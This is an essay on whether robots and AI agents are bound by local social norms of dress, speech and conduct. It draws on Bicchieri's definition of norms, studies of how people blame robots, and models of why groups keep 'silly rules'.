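# Whether AI agents should follow the local social norms that bind people

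## What social norms are and how they are kept up

Social norms are a group's unwritten rules about how to behave, such as where to sit, what to wear, what not to say and how close to stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms in general as rules, kept in place by social pressure, about what a group's members may, must and must not do in different situations. Robots, driverless cars, chatbots and software agents now act in places where people live by such rules, and nobody has settled whether the machines should follow them too.

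Suppose a robot starts work in the common room of a care home. One resident has sat in the chair by the window every afternoon for years, and the others leave it free for her. Nobody seems to be watching the television, but changing the channel without asking would cause an argument. The residents line up for snacks in an order that a stranger could not guess. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar norms, begins with a similar scene. A new member of staff has to work out such rules on the first day, mostly by watching people and noticing their disapproval, and a care robot can face the same task.

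Almost everyone would agree that the new care worker has to follow the rule about the chair by the window. It is less clear whether the robot has to, especially when the residents themselves disagree about the rule.

The robot is one example of an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions towards a goal. Some agents have a body, such as the driverless taxis that carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities. Others are only software, such as chatbots or programs that send messages and post in online communities. A language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text, can control either kind. In their 2026 test, Li and colleagues had general-purpose models control a newcomer moving about simulated cafés, shops and a post office. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

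The norms discussed here cover dress, speech and conduct. Dress norms govern what a body wears or shows, so they are relevant to robots and to the on-screen figures that some chatbots have. Speech norms cover forms of address, forbidden topics and swearing, and are relevant to anything that produces language. Conduct norms cover everything else, such as whose turn it is, how close to come to someone, and when to let another car in.

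### A definition, and a red bandanna

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P, which may be a handful of people or a whole nation. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
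2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that (a) they believe enough of the others follow it and (b) they believe enough of the others expect them to follow it.

Some people comply only if, in addition to (b), they believe that the others want them to comply and may sanction them. A sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm, from a frown or silence to exclusion or force. Bicchieri calls the belief in (a) an empirical expectation and the belief in (b) a normative expectation. In short, a social norm is a rule that people in a group follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to follow it too.

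Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a dress norm that fits these conditions. A group of motorcyclists races every Sunday, and each member wears a visible red bandanna. A member wears his because he knows the rule (condition 1), sees the others wearing theirs (2a), and knows that they think he ought to wear his and would take offence if he didn't (2b).

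If the others keep wearing bandannas but stop caring who else does, the rule becomes a mere fashion, which a member can follow or ignore without reproach. If they still demand bandannas but have stopped wearing them, (a) fails, and a member whose preference depended on it loses his reason to conform. Bicchieri also imagines the last person on earth with a bandanna in his pocket. He might put it on out of nostalgia, but nobody is left to read the signal or mind its absence. A devout man who wears a skullcap as part of his compact with God, by contrast, would wear it whatever other people did. An observer therefore cannot tell from the garment alone whether the wearer is following a social norm.

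A norm can also shape behaviour even when nobody is seen following it. *The Grammar of Society* retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who were expected to return favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return.

The 2006 definition also requires S to be a "mixed-motive game", a situation in which people's interests conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating. In the snack queue, for example, two residents reach the trolley together, and each can wait for a turn or push in. The payoffs below are the ones *The Rules We Live By* uses for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of this type.

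| First resident | Second resident | First resident's payoff with no norm | First resident's ranking as a follower of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | Best |
| Pushes in | Pushes in | 1 | Second |
| Pushes in | Waits | 4 | Third |
| Waits | Pushes in | 0 | Worst |

Without a norm, each resident does better by pushing in, which gives 4 points instead of 3 if the other waits and 1 instead of 0 if the other pushes in. Both therefore push in and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Residents who follow a norm of waiting rank the outcomes differently. When two of them meet, both waiting and both pushing in are stable results, and which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If the four outcomes, ranked from best to worst, count for 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, waiting is the better choice when the other is more than 50% likely to wait.

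Dress norms fit this clause poorly, since it is hard to see what anyone would selfishly gain by leaving off a bandanna. By 2014 Bicchieri accepted that some norms don't arise from such a dilemma. She held only that any norm, however it arose, leaves a group with two stable states, one in which everyone follows it and one in which nobody does. This looser version suits the subject better because it allows for silly rules, which are norms that a group enforces even though they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Many dress codes are silly rules in this sense.

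### Conventions, laws, morals and habits

A convention is a shared way of doing something that each person follows because it is in their interest to do what the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. On his analysis, everyone conforms and expects everyone else to. They have roughly the same preferences, and each prefers that all conform so long as at least all but one do. They would have the same preference about some other regularity if at least all but one followed that instead. All this is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. Where all the other drivers keep right, a driver needs no threat to do the same, because the alternative is a collision. The snack queue is different,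 since a selfish resident who expects the others to wait has all the more reason to push in.

Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention is in place, each person can see that the others expect and want conformity, and people reproach those who break it. Margaret Gilbert answered that this shows only a tendency, because a group could in theory keep up a convention without enforcing it. Her point is a good reason to distinguish conventions from norms. Wayne Davis denied that fashions solve a coordination problem, arguing that we do not usually care how other people dress. Where people do care, as the motorcyclists did, the dress code is already a social norm.

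The state makes laws and specifies whom each one binds, under what conditions and with what penalty. Social norms are vaguer in all these respects, and they seldom begin on a particular date. Laws and norms can also conflict, as when a country forbids bribing officials but its people bribe them freely and see little wrong with it.

Moral requirements apply regardless of what others do. In Bicchieri's comparison, someone who doesn't pay dues because nobody else pays has a reasonable excuse, but a soldier who kills prisoners because his comrades did has none. She grants that this distinction is debatable. Her earlier chapter cites the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers as evidence of how far even the deepest commitments can weaken when everyone around has abandoned them.

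A personal habit does not depend on other people. Most people brush their teeth in the morning and would continue if the rest of the town stopped. Pittsburgh residents expect one another to wear coats in winter, but they wear them because of the cold.

Keeping to the correct side of the road is a convention, because each driver gains by matching the others. It is usually also a law, with penalties for breaking it. *The Rules We Live By* argues that it is a social norm too, because a driver who ignores it endangers other people, and they blame him for it.

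### Why most sanctions are hard to read

Groups maintain norms partly by giving praise and status to people who follow them and by gossiping about, ridiculing or excluding those who don't. Some people also comply because they want to please others or because they find the expectation reasonable, which is why travellers leave tips in roadside diners they will never visit again. But for a newcomer who does not yet know the rules, much of the evidence comes from other people's reactions, and most of it is hidden.

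Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, had 257 Dutch adults report over two weeks on behaviour they had found immoral, unacceptable or improper, and on how they had responded. They told someone else behind the offender's back in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8% (one person could do several of these). Even when they were present and could have spoken up, they confronted the offender only 42.6% of the time.

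Fear of retaliation probably explains much of this. Participants with less power than the offender were more likely to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and less likely to confront them. They were more willing to confront people they valued, and much more willing when they were the victims themselves. These are self-reports from one country, and they mix serious wrongs with bad manners. Still, they suggest that a newcomer whom nobody yet values will be among the last to be told about a mistake they have made.

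The strength of a reaction is also a poor guide to how serious a violation was. The psychologist Bertram Malle, writing in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), described how children tell strict rules from mere tendencies by the response to breaking them, which is severe for a rule and mild or absent for a tendency. Among the Dutch adults, however, the worse a violation seemed, the less likely they were to confront the offender and the more likely they were to gossip or stay away. An offender who meets with silence may therefore have done something minor or something serious.

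Even when people are openly sanctioned, they may not know which rule they broke. A frown in the snack queue could be about their place in line, their distance from the next person, or something unrelated that happened earlier. Prohibitions are even harder to learn by watching, because when everyone obeys them there are no violations to observe. Visitors to a foreign country learn by trial and error that they should not stare at passers-by or touch people they hardly know while talking to them.

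The accepted way to show disapproval also varies from place to place. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* drew on ratings by 22,863 people and found that people considered gossip more appropriate in countries where they considered it less appropriate to confront offenders physically or shut them out. A visitor used to open criticism could spend a long time in a place where people gossip instead without noticing any sanction.

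### Why norms differ and change

Some breaches look bad almost everywhere, while many other norms vary between societies. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* used examples of breaches chosen to work across countries, including a person singing in a library and one listening to music on headphones at a funeral. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies whose morality gives more weight to care and liberty than to purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour considered vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in a particular situation.

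National averages miss much of the variation in norms, because the population in Bicchieri's definition can be very small. An office may treat dressing down on Fridays as a fashion that anyone can ignore, while a teenage gang in Los Angeles punishes members who break its dress code. Norms can also differ by rank, even among people at the same table. In the thirteenth century, a peasant could slurp from his spoon without giving offence, but a nobleman could not.

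A norm depends on what people believe about one another, so it can change as fast as those beliefs do. Bicchieri gives smoking and sexual mores as examples of rapid change. Similarly, in laboratory games modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate a great deal at first, but cooperation falls steeply once a few of them stop. These beliefs can also keep a norm in place, since people who privately dislike it may never discover that their neighbours do too.

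Eriksson and colleagues compared participants' answers with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A newcomer who arrives during such a shift gets mixed signals even from people who know the place well. When American companies adopted casual Fridays, friends of Bicchieri's came to work in jeans and found everyone else dressed as usual. The next Friday they went back to suits, but by then more of their colleagues were wearing jeans.

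## Whether a norm made for people applies to a machine

Suppose the care-home robot parks in front of the chair by the window, and the resident who always sits there can't get to it. To say that the rule about the chair applies to the robot could mean any of three things. The rule might cover robots as well as people, so that the robot has broken it. The robot, or the company that runs it, might have a reason to follow the rule. Or the residents might react as they would to a person who took the chair.

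Any of these can be true without the others. People kick vending machines that swallow their coins, though hardly anyone thinks a vending machine can break a rule. A company that doesn't want to lose its contract has a reason to keep its robot away from the chair, even if the rule covers only people. And a rule can cover someone who has no reason to follow it, as rules of etiquette sometimes do.

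### Rules that apply without giving a reason

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two uses of the word "should" in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). In one, the advice depends on what the person wants. If a friend tells a traveller that he should take a certain train because she thinks he is going home, she has to take the advice back when she learns that he is going somewhere else.

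Rules of etiquette apply to people whether or not they care about following them. For example, a guest should answer an invitation written in the third person in the third person. A guest who thinks this rule is nonsense still breaks it if he sends a chatty reply. Similarly, a club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not say he was mistaken when he hears that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there.

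Yet the guest may have had no reason to reply in the third person. *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, an earlier paper by Foot, argued that either people can create reasons for acting just by putting together some silly rules and adding the word "should", or a "should" of this kind does not by itself give anyone a reason. Foot went on to argue that moral requirements don't by themselves give anyone a reason either. That claim is far more controversial, but the point about etiquette doesn't depend on it.

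*Foot-Notes* (1971), a reply to Foot, objected that etiquette would give no reasons if nobody's desires or interests had anything to do with its rules. This helps in thinking about machines because it brings in other people's interests. A robot does not care about its reputation, but the resident wants her chair, and anyone who cares about her has a reason to keep the robot out of the way.

Foot's argument implies that not caring what people think no more excuses a robot than it excuses a rude guest. But the guest and the club member were people, and the rules already covered them. Whether a rule covers a robot at all is a separate question, and definitions of a norm don't settle it.

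*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm much as Bicchieri does, but adds a measure of how strongly people demand or forbid the action. The measure runs from -1 for the strictest prohibitions, through 0 for what is merely permitted, to +1 for the strictest requirements. Members of a community make these demands of each other, so whether a norm applies to a robot depends on whether they also make them of the robot. Malle and colleagues expect that they will, at least in health care, education and security.

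If most others in a community hold the beliefs behind a local norm, the robot can break that norm without sharing them, just as a tourist can.

### Who has pushed into the queue?

A norm subject is someone whose conduct a group means its norm to govern. If a robot sent out for coffee drives past six waiting people to the counter, there are at least three possible answers to whose conduct the queueing norm governs.

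One view is that the norm governs the robot's owner or operator, and the robot is an instrument. If a robot goes ahead of six people in a queue, its owner has pushed in and owes them an apology, just as if the owner had shoved a shopping trolley in front of them. This is convincing if the owner was steering the robot. It is less convincing if the owner neither ordered nor foresaw the move. The owner is then at fault for carelessness with a machine, but strictly speaking nobody has pushed in, even though six people have lost their turn.

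The operator may also be hard to find. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) followed delivery robots along crowded city streets, where pedestrians kept sidestepping at the last moment to let them through. One operator watched a robot from a distance and slipped into a shop when the customer came to collect the order, to avoid being seen. A pedestrian who wanted to complain would have found only the robot.

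Another answer is that the robot itself is the norm subject. People in the queue can then tell it to go to the back, which works if the robot complies. Sanctions are a problem, though, because it is hard to see how a frown could leave a robot worse off. A frown can only inform the robot, and only if the robot can recognise it and change what it does. If it can't, treating the robot as the norm subject lets people blame it but gives them no way to improve its behaviour, while the company that built it escapes criticism.

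The robot might instead represent whoever sent it, like a colleague who fetches someone's coffee. Its place in the queue is then the sender's place. If everyone would let a nurse through with an urgent blood sample, the nurse can send a robot through with it, but nobody can claim two places by sending two robots. If the robot is rude, that reflects on the sender, whether or not the sender foresaw it. This view works only if people know whom the robot represents, which is not obvious when one company's delivery robot carries a restaurant's food to a customer.

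Experiments on blame lend some support to the first answer. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025) reports three experiments with 746 US residents. In one of the two that included robots, 179 people read about a pet, a robot, a child or an employee who knocked down a man entering a gated backyard. The man was either a criminal or an elderly neighbour with dementia. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much praise or blame the attacker deserved, and how much the owner, parent or employer did.

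| Who attacked the man | Blame for the owner, parent or employer, compared with the attacker | Praise for the owner, parent or employer, compared with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.91 points more | 1.68 points less |
| Robot | 0.98 points more | 0.69 points less |
| Child | No clear difference | 1.77 points less |
| Employee | 1.64 points less | 2.29 points less |

When the robot did harm, participants treated it more like a dog than like a security guard. The owner still got more of the blame, even though the gate was there to make the owner look less negligent. But these were attacks, and people may be quicker to look for a responsible human when a robot injures someone than when it shows bad manners.

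The answer can differ from machine to machine. A remote-controlled robot is plainly an instrument, and a chatbot that writes letters in someone's name is a representative. Treating the machine itself as subject to the norm makes most sense when it stays among the same people for a long time and can adjust when they correct it, as a care robot might.

### What the norm is for

Often there is no need to choose between these answers. If a machine that broke the norm would undermine its benefit to the people who keep it, as a person who broke it would, the norm should apply to the machine, whoever is responsible for what the machine does.

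The norm of quiet in a library clearly applies to robots, because it exists to let people read without disturbance, and a noisy robot disturbs them as much as a noisy visitor does. The norm does not apply to a chatbot that answers silently on a screen, however much text it produces, because it does not disturb the other readers.

A robot should not push into a queue, because everyone behind it would wait longer, just as they would if a person pushed in. It is harder to say whether a robot may hold a place for someone at all. Standing in line takes time and is tiring, which limits how many queues people join. A robot can wait all night with almost no inconvenience to the person who sent it, and someone with ten robots could take ten places. If part of the point of a queue is that everyone who wants something has to wait for it, robots may need a stricter rule than people do.

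Whether a norm about covering the body applies to a robot depends on the norm's purpose. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists several functions of clothes for people, including comfort, protection, modesty, and the display of such things as class, gender, age and profession. A robot does not get cold, but modesty is more complicated. If a rule of modesty protects the wearer's dignity, a robot has none to protect. If it spares onlookers the sight of a naked body, a lifelike robot might raise a difficulty that a metal box on wheels does not. If covering up shows respect for a place or a faith, an uncovered robot of any shape could offend people, but a covered one could also offend them if they took it for mockery.

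People who keep the same dress code may disagree about which of these purposes it serves. If they do, the test cannot settle what a robot should wear. This question has already come up with the humanoid robot Sophia in Saudi Arabia.

Research on robot clothing has mostly asked what robots and their users need, rather than whether human clothing norms apply to robots. *Material Driven HRI Design* (2026) defines clothes for robots as removable coverings that help a robot meet the social and functional requirements of a place. The right material can show what the robot does and where it belongs, and can encourage or discourage touch. *A utility belt for an agricultural robot* (2023) describes a belt for a farm robot that carries crates of basil. Its designer argued that robot clothes should not mimic human clothes but can serve some of the same functions. The belt marks the robot as part of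 the farm team, protects it from water and soil, and lets it carry accessories for different tasks.

Modesty is on neither list. A designer who followed either approach would put a headscarf on a robot only if it served a listed purpose, such as showing which institution the robot belonged to. That is a reasonable way to design a robot, but it does not address the objection that the local rule is about modesty and the robot is breaking it.

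Shaking hands is harder still, because it is unclear what a handshake does. If it expresses goodwill, a robot that has none can only imitate the gesture. If it spares people the awkwardness of holding out a hand that nobody takes, a robot with hands ought to shake, and one without hands is excused, as a person whose hands are full would be. There is some evidence that people can feel this kind of awkwardness with a machine. Participants in a Japanese experiment, *Embarrassment in HRI* (2026), tried to save face in front of a robot after an embarrassing moment, most often by justifying themselves.

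Finally, some norms have no known purpose, so the test cannot settle whether they apply to a machine. Foot's rule about replying in the third person may be one of them. For such a norm, it matters much more whom the norm binds. An AI agent that answers invitations for a user represents that user, and the host will read its reply as the user's own. If the reply is too familiar, the host will think the user rude. The agent should therefore write in the third person unless the user has decided otherwise, even though the rule is silly. No such argument applies to a robot that represents nobody.

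### How people judge machines that break norms

Experiments can test whether people will react. The best-known early one tested a slightly different question, whether people are polite to machines. In this study, published in 1994 and described in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated that computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them. The researchers concluded that people automatically treat computers as social beings.

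Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. Participants might have been polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share everything online. FORRT's register of replications, under *Are People Polite to Computers?*, lists another failed replication, a 2020 attempt with a robot. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people did not show robots the small everyday consideration they show other people. The early finding is therefore weak support for any claim about today's machines. Even if it had held up, it would not settle whether norms made for people apply to machines, because someone who sees no need to spare a robot's feelings may still be annoyed when it interrupts.

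Studies of blame address this question more directly. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz told 633 people about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners aboard. A repairman, a repair robot or a stationary AI could send it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner instead of four. In earlier versions of the experiment, people blamed a human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed a robot more for leaving it alone. About 30% of participants in those versions rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of the others gave the same kinds of reasons for blaming a machine as for blaming a person.

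Later results are mixed. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports one set of experiments in which it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. This suggests that people don't simply want robots to save the greatest number. A train about to kill miners is very different from a coffee queue, but these studies show that most people are willing to judge a machine's conduct and may demand something different of it than of a person.

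In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) tested more ordinary misconduct with a real robot. Participants played a competitive scavenger hunt against a mobile robot with an arm. For one group, the robot made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory, used up part of the participant's turn, took the participant's object instead of its own, and damaged boxes marked "fragile". This group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than a control group. The noise and the stolen turn resemble the library and queue cases. But the same participants saw all four offences, so we can't separate the effects of these two from those of the theft and the damage by comparing the groups.

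In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told 36 five- and six-year-olds in Changsha, China, about people and robots that kept or broke rules about waiting in line, giving up a seat and dropping litter. The children then decided whom a runaway vehicle should hit and rated their decision on a seven-point scale. They rated sacrificing a rule-breaker to save a rule-keeper 6.20 when both were human and 6.13 when both were robots. Overall, the ratings did not differ significantly between humans and robots.

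This is consistent with young children holding robots to the same conventions as people, but the evidence is indirect. In the main task, the children were not asked to compare a robot that cut in line with a person who did, and 36 children are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Speech norms seem to apply less directly to machines. According to *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), earlier studies found that people tolerate crass or disparaging humour better from robots than from other people. UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness* summarises a 2025 study in which people's view of how polite a phrase was depended partly on whether they thought a person or a machine was speaking. A voice assistant that copied a polite local speaker word for word might therefore not seem equally polite.

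*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* surveyed researchers about how following social norms affects the way people see a robot. Experiments had already found that people prefer robots that follow social norms, but each experiment covered only a particular scenario. In an interactive session, specialists debated whether robots should follow human norms or researchers should develop norms for robots. A robot can do both, by waiting its turn like everyone else and also following rules written only for machines.

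### Whether a humanlike shape raises expectations

The coal-mine experiment also varied the machine's appearance. Participants saw drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI or a man. They applied the different standard found earlier to the mechanical robot, blaming it more for doing nothing, but not to the humanoid. Malle and Scheutz described the two robots in identical words, so the difference came from the drawings alone.

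Movement may have a similar effect. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that at times interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants the robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it stayed still. The lapses reduced its influence and participants' trust in it in both cases. With the animated robot, however, participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, rose during the lapses, and those with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often.

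IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports the researchers' interpretation that people take a motionless robot's error for a malfunction and an animated robot's error for a social offence. The robot, Pepper, had the same humanoid body throughout, so the experiment tested expressive movement and provides little evidence about the effect of shape. Trust fell whether Pepper was animated or motionless, which suggests that a stiff, machine-like manner does not excuse a robot for interrupting.

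*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) concludes from a large body of work that the more humanlike a robot looks, the more human qualities people generally attribute to it, including abilities it may not have. They will probably also expect it to know how to behave. But not every humanlike feature matters. In the Japanese study of embarrassment, participants used the same face-saving strategies regardless of what the robot's face looked like.

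If so, designers have some control over which norms people apply to a robot, for example through the clothes they give it. *Designing Robot Identity* (2024) examines how clothing, voice and task affect the gender people see in a robot. For the study, researchers made feminine and masculine outfits for a robot hotel receptionist, based on American ideas of what women and men wear. A company that dresses its receptionist robot as a woman invites people to see it as one, so the company can't easily claim that local rules about women's dress are irrelevant to the robot.

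## Reasons for AI agents to follow local norms

If the rule about the chair by the window covers the care-home robot, someone still needs a reason to make the robot obey it. That reason has to come from the people around the robot or those who deployed it. People may need to predict what the robot will do, and norms in general may weaken if machines ignore them. The residents' commitments may also deserve respect, and following norms may be a safer goal for AI than the alternatives. Some of these reasons apply to norms about queuing and others to norms about headscarves, but none applies to every norm.

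### People plan around what others will do

The argument from predictability has three premises:

1. People plan what they do around what they expect others nearby to do.
2. Where a group keeps a norm, its members expect others to follow it, and they expect the same of a machine that does a person's job.
3. A machine that breaks the norm upsets their plans, so that they have to stop, step aside or start again.

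If all three are true, whoever runs the machine has a reason to make it follow the norm.

Surprise may be unpleasant even when it delays nobody. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* points out that the behaviour adults approve of is, on average, more common and therefore more familiar. People tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events cause arousal that they usually dislike. Much everyday enforcement of norms may therefore just be people feeling bad when they see unfamiliar behaviour and being less friendly to whoever is responsible. A robot that stood too close to people could meet hostility for this reason alone.

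A machine can, however, be predictable without following any human norm. Trams don't give way to pedestrians, and people walk safely beside them because they know this. If every delivery robot stopped whenever someone came within two metres, people would soon learn to walk around them. The philosopher Laura Valentini (2024) makes a similar point in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* about a restaurant customer who never tips. Once the waiter knows this, he doesn't expect a tip, but the customer still breaks the norm by leaving nothing.

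People need time to learn how a machine behaves, and many will encounter it only once. A pedestrian facing an unfamiliar robot has little basis for predicting what it will do except how people usually behave on that pavement. If ten companies' robots behave in ten different ways, she also has to remember how each company's robots behave. If they all follow local norms, she can rely on what she already knows.

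The argument is therefore strong for brief encounters between strangers, and for norms that people plan around, such as queueing and passing on a pavement. It is weaker in a care home, where residents see the same robot every day and will learn its habits within weeks. It gives almost no reason to follow a dress code, since whether a robot covers its head doesn't affect how people plan their movements.

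### How a group can use silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defends norms that have no direct practical benefit. It begins with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. The men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, keep the arrows warm, and carry far more than they need. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

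An AI system that learned to make arrows by working out what helps an arrow fly would leave out much of this and so break Awá norms. One man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast silly rules with important ones, where one person's obedience directly benefits someone else, as obeying a speed limit does. A group may care deeply about both kinds. To explain why groups have so many silly rules, the 2018 paper models a group whose members have to find out whether the others will enforce its rules:

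1. The group has a fixed set of rules, some important and some silly. A proportion θ of its members are punishers, who always act against a violation, and the rest never do. Nobody knows θ.
2. Two members meet, and chance decides which rule governs their meeting. A punisher pays a small cost, c, to show that he or she is one.
3. Chance makes one member the possible victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
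4. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 point if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses.
5. Before each meeting, members can leave the group and get nothing from then on.

Ignoring c, a victim under an important rule can expect θ × 1 + (1 − θ) × (−1) = 2θ − 1 points, which is positive only if more than half the members are punishers. Members therefore need a good estimate of θ, and they can improve it only by meeting one another. Each meeting gives them the same information under either kind of rule, but they risk losing a point under an important rule and lose at most c under a silly one.

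A member's estimate of θ is α/(α + β), where α counts the punishers met so far and β the non-punishers. A long-standing member might start with counts of 30 and 20, which give 0.6. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or about 0.59. After an upheaval, such as the arrival of many strangers, the same member's counts might shrink to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but one more non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4. Membership then no longer seems worthwhile, even though the group hasn't changed.

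Silly rules can prevent this mistake. In the model, they add meetings without displacing important ones. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, a member sees about nine harmless meetings for each one with something at stake, so early bad luck has time to average out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when c is zero and the share of silly rules approaches 100%, members would gain nothing from being told θ, because they can learn it without risk.

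They then simulated groups of 100 members, 1,000 groups for each setting.

| Members' estimate of θ at the start | True θ | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, with high confidence | 0.6 | Groups lose more members and collapse more often |
| 0.6, with little confidence | 0.6 | If c is low, more groups survive and keep their members |
| 0.6, with little confidence | 0.4 | If c is low, groups collapse sooner, which spares members further losses |

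In the second case, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten meetings involved a silly rule still existed after 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before their size stabilized.

Silly rules are thus a kind of insurance, and in quiet times they are only a burden. They also work only if enforcing them takes very little from the punishers. When punishers lost 0.02 points per meeting (c = 0.02), the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, even when everyone was confident. If nine meetings in ten are silly, a punisher loses 0.2 points for every important meeting, which is at least as much as the expected gain from that meeting when θ is 0.6. The model also leaves out the burden of obeying the rules, which must be considerable for Awá arrow-makers.

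### Practice in enforcing rules

A second, overlapping group of researchers found another possible use for silly rules. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world where AI agents gather berries. Each population had twelve agents, eight of which played at a time. The agents began by moving at random and learned by trial and error from what they could see and the points they scored.

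A berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of further berries to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries and was unlikely to work out which one had poisoned it. Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world. The first had no rules. In the second, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour, which only the other agents could see. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third added a silly rule, under which eating a certain harmless berry led to the same colour change and punishment.

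Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a rule against pink berries they did, because the punishment came soon after the offence. Once they had learned, the group's total score was higher, even after deducting the losses from punishment. The silly rule sped up the learning. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the silly rule against 15 without it. Those with the rule scored significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. They had no significant advantage at the beginning or end of training.

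The order in which the agents learned explains the result. They first stopped firing at agents that had done nothing wrong, then became good at hitting offenders, and only then began to avoid forbidden berries. Agents have to learn to obey each rule separately, but skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another. With two forbidden berries, there were more offenders to practise on, so the agents became effective punishers sooner and began to avoid the poisonous berries sooner.

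The design made this transfer easy because offenders looked the same whichever berry they had eaten, whereas people have to recognise violations that look nothing alike. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people adjust how they punish after watching others, which makes some transfer plausible. But the simulated agents had to learn from scratch, while adults in an established community already know how to show disapproval. The benefit disappeared once the agents had learned, so it may be small in such a community.

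### What happens when machines ignore the rules

These models supply the first two premises of an argument about machines. The first is that groups depend on the enforcement of their important rules, and the second is that silly rules give members an easy way to see that rules are enforced or to practice enforcing them. The third premise is that if many machines ignored the silly rules, people would lose some of this evidence and practice. If all three premises hold, machines that ignored a silly rule such as a dress code could weaken the rules against theft and violence.

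The law scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both studies. She also co-wrote *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which describes silly rules as essential to the stability of a normative system. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses machines directly, warning that "norm-blind agents" could, if they spread widely, wear down the unspoken agreements and mutual expectations that people rely on to live together.

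The papers give no data for the third premise. Neither simulation put machines among people, and the 2018 paper left for future research whether many artificial agents that ignored silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would have the same effect on a group as having fewer silly rules.

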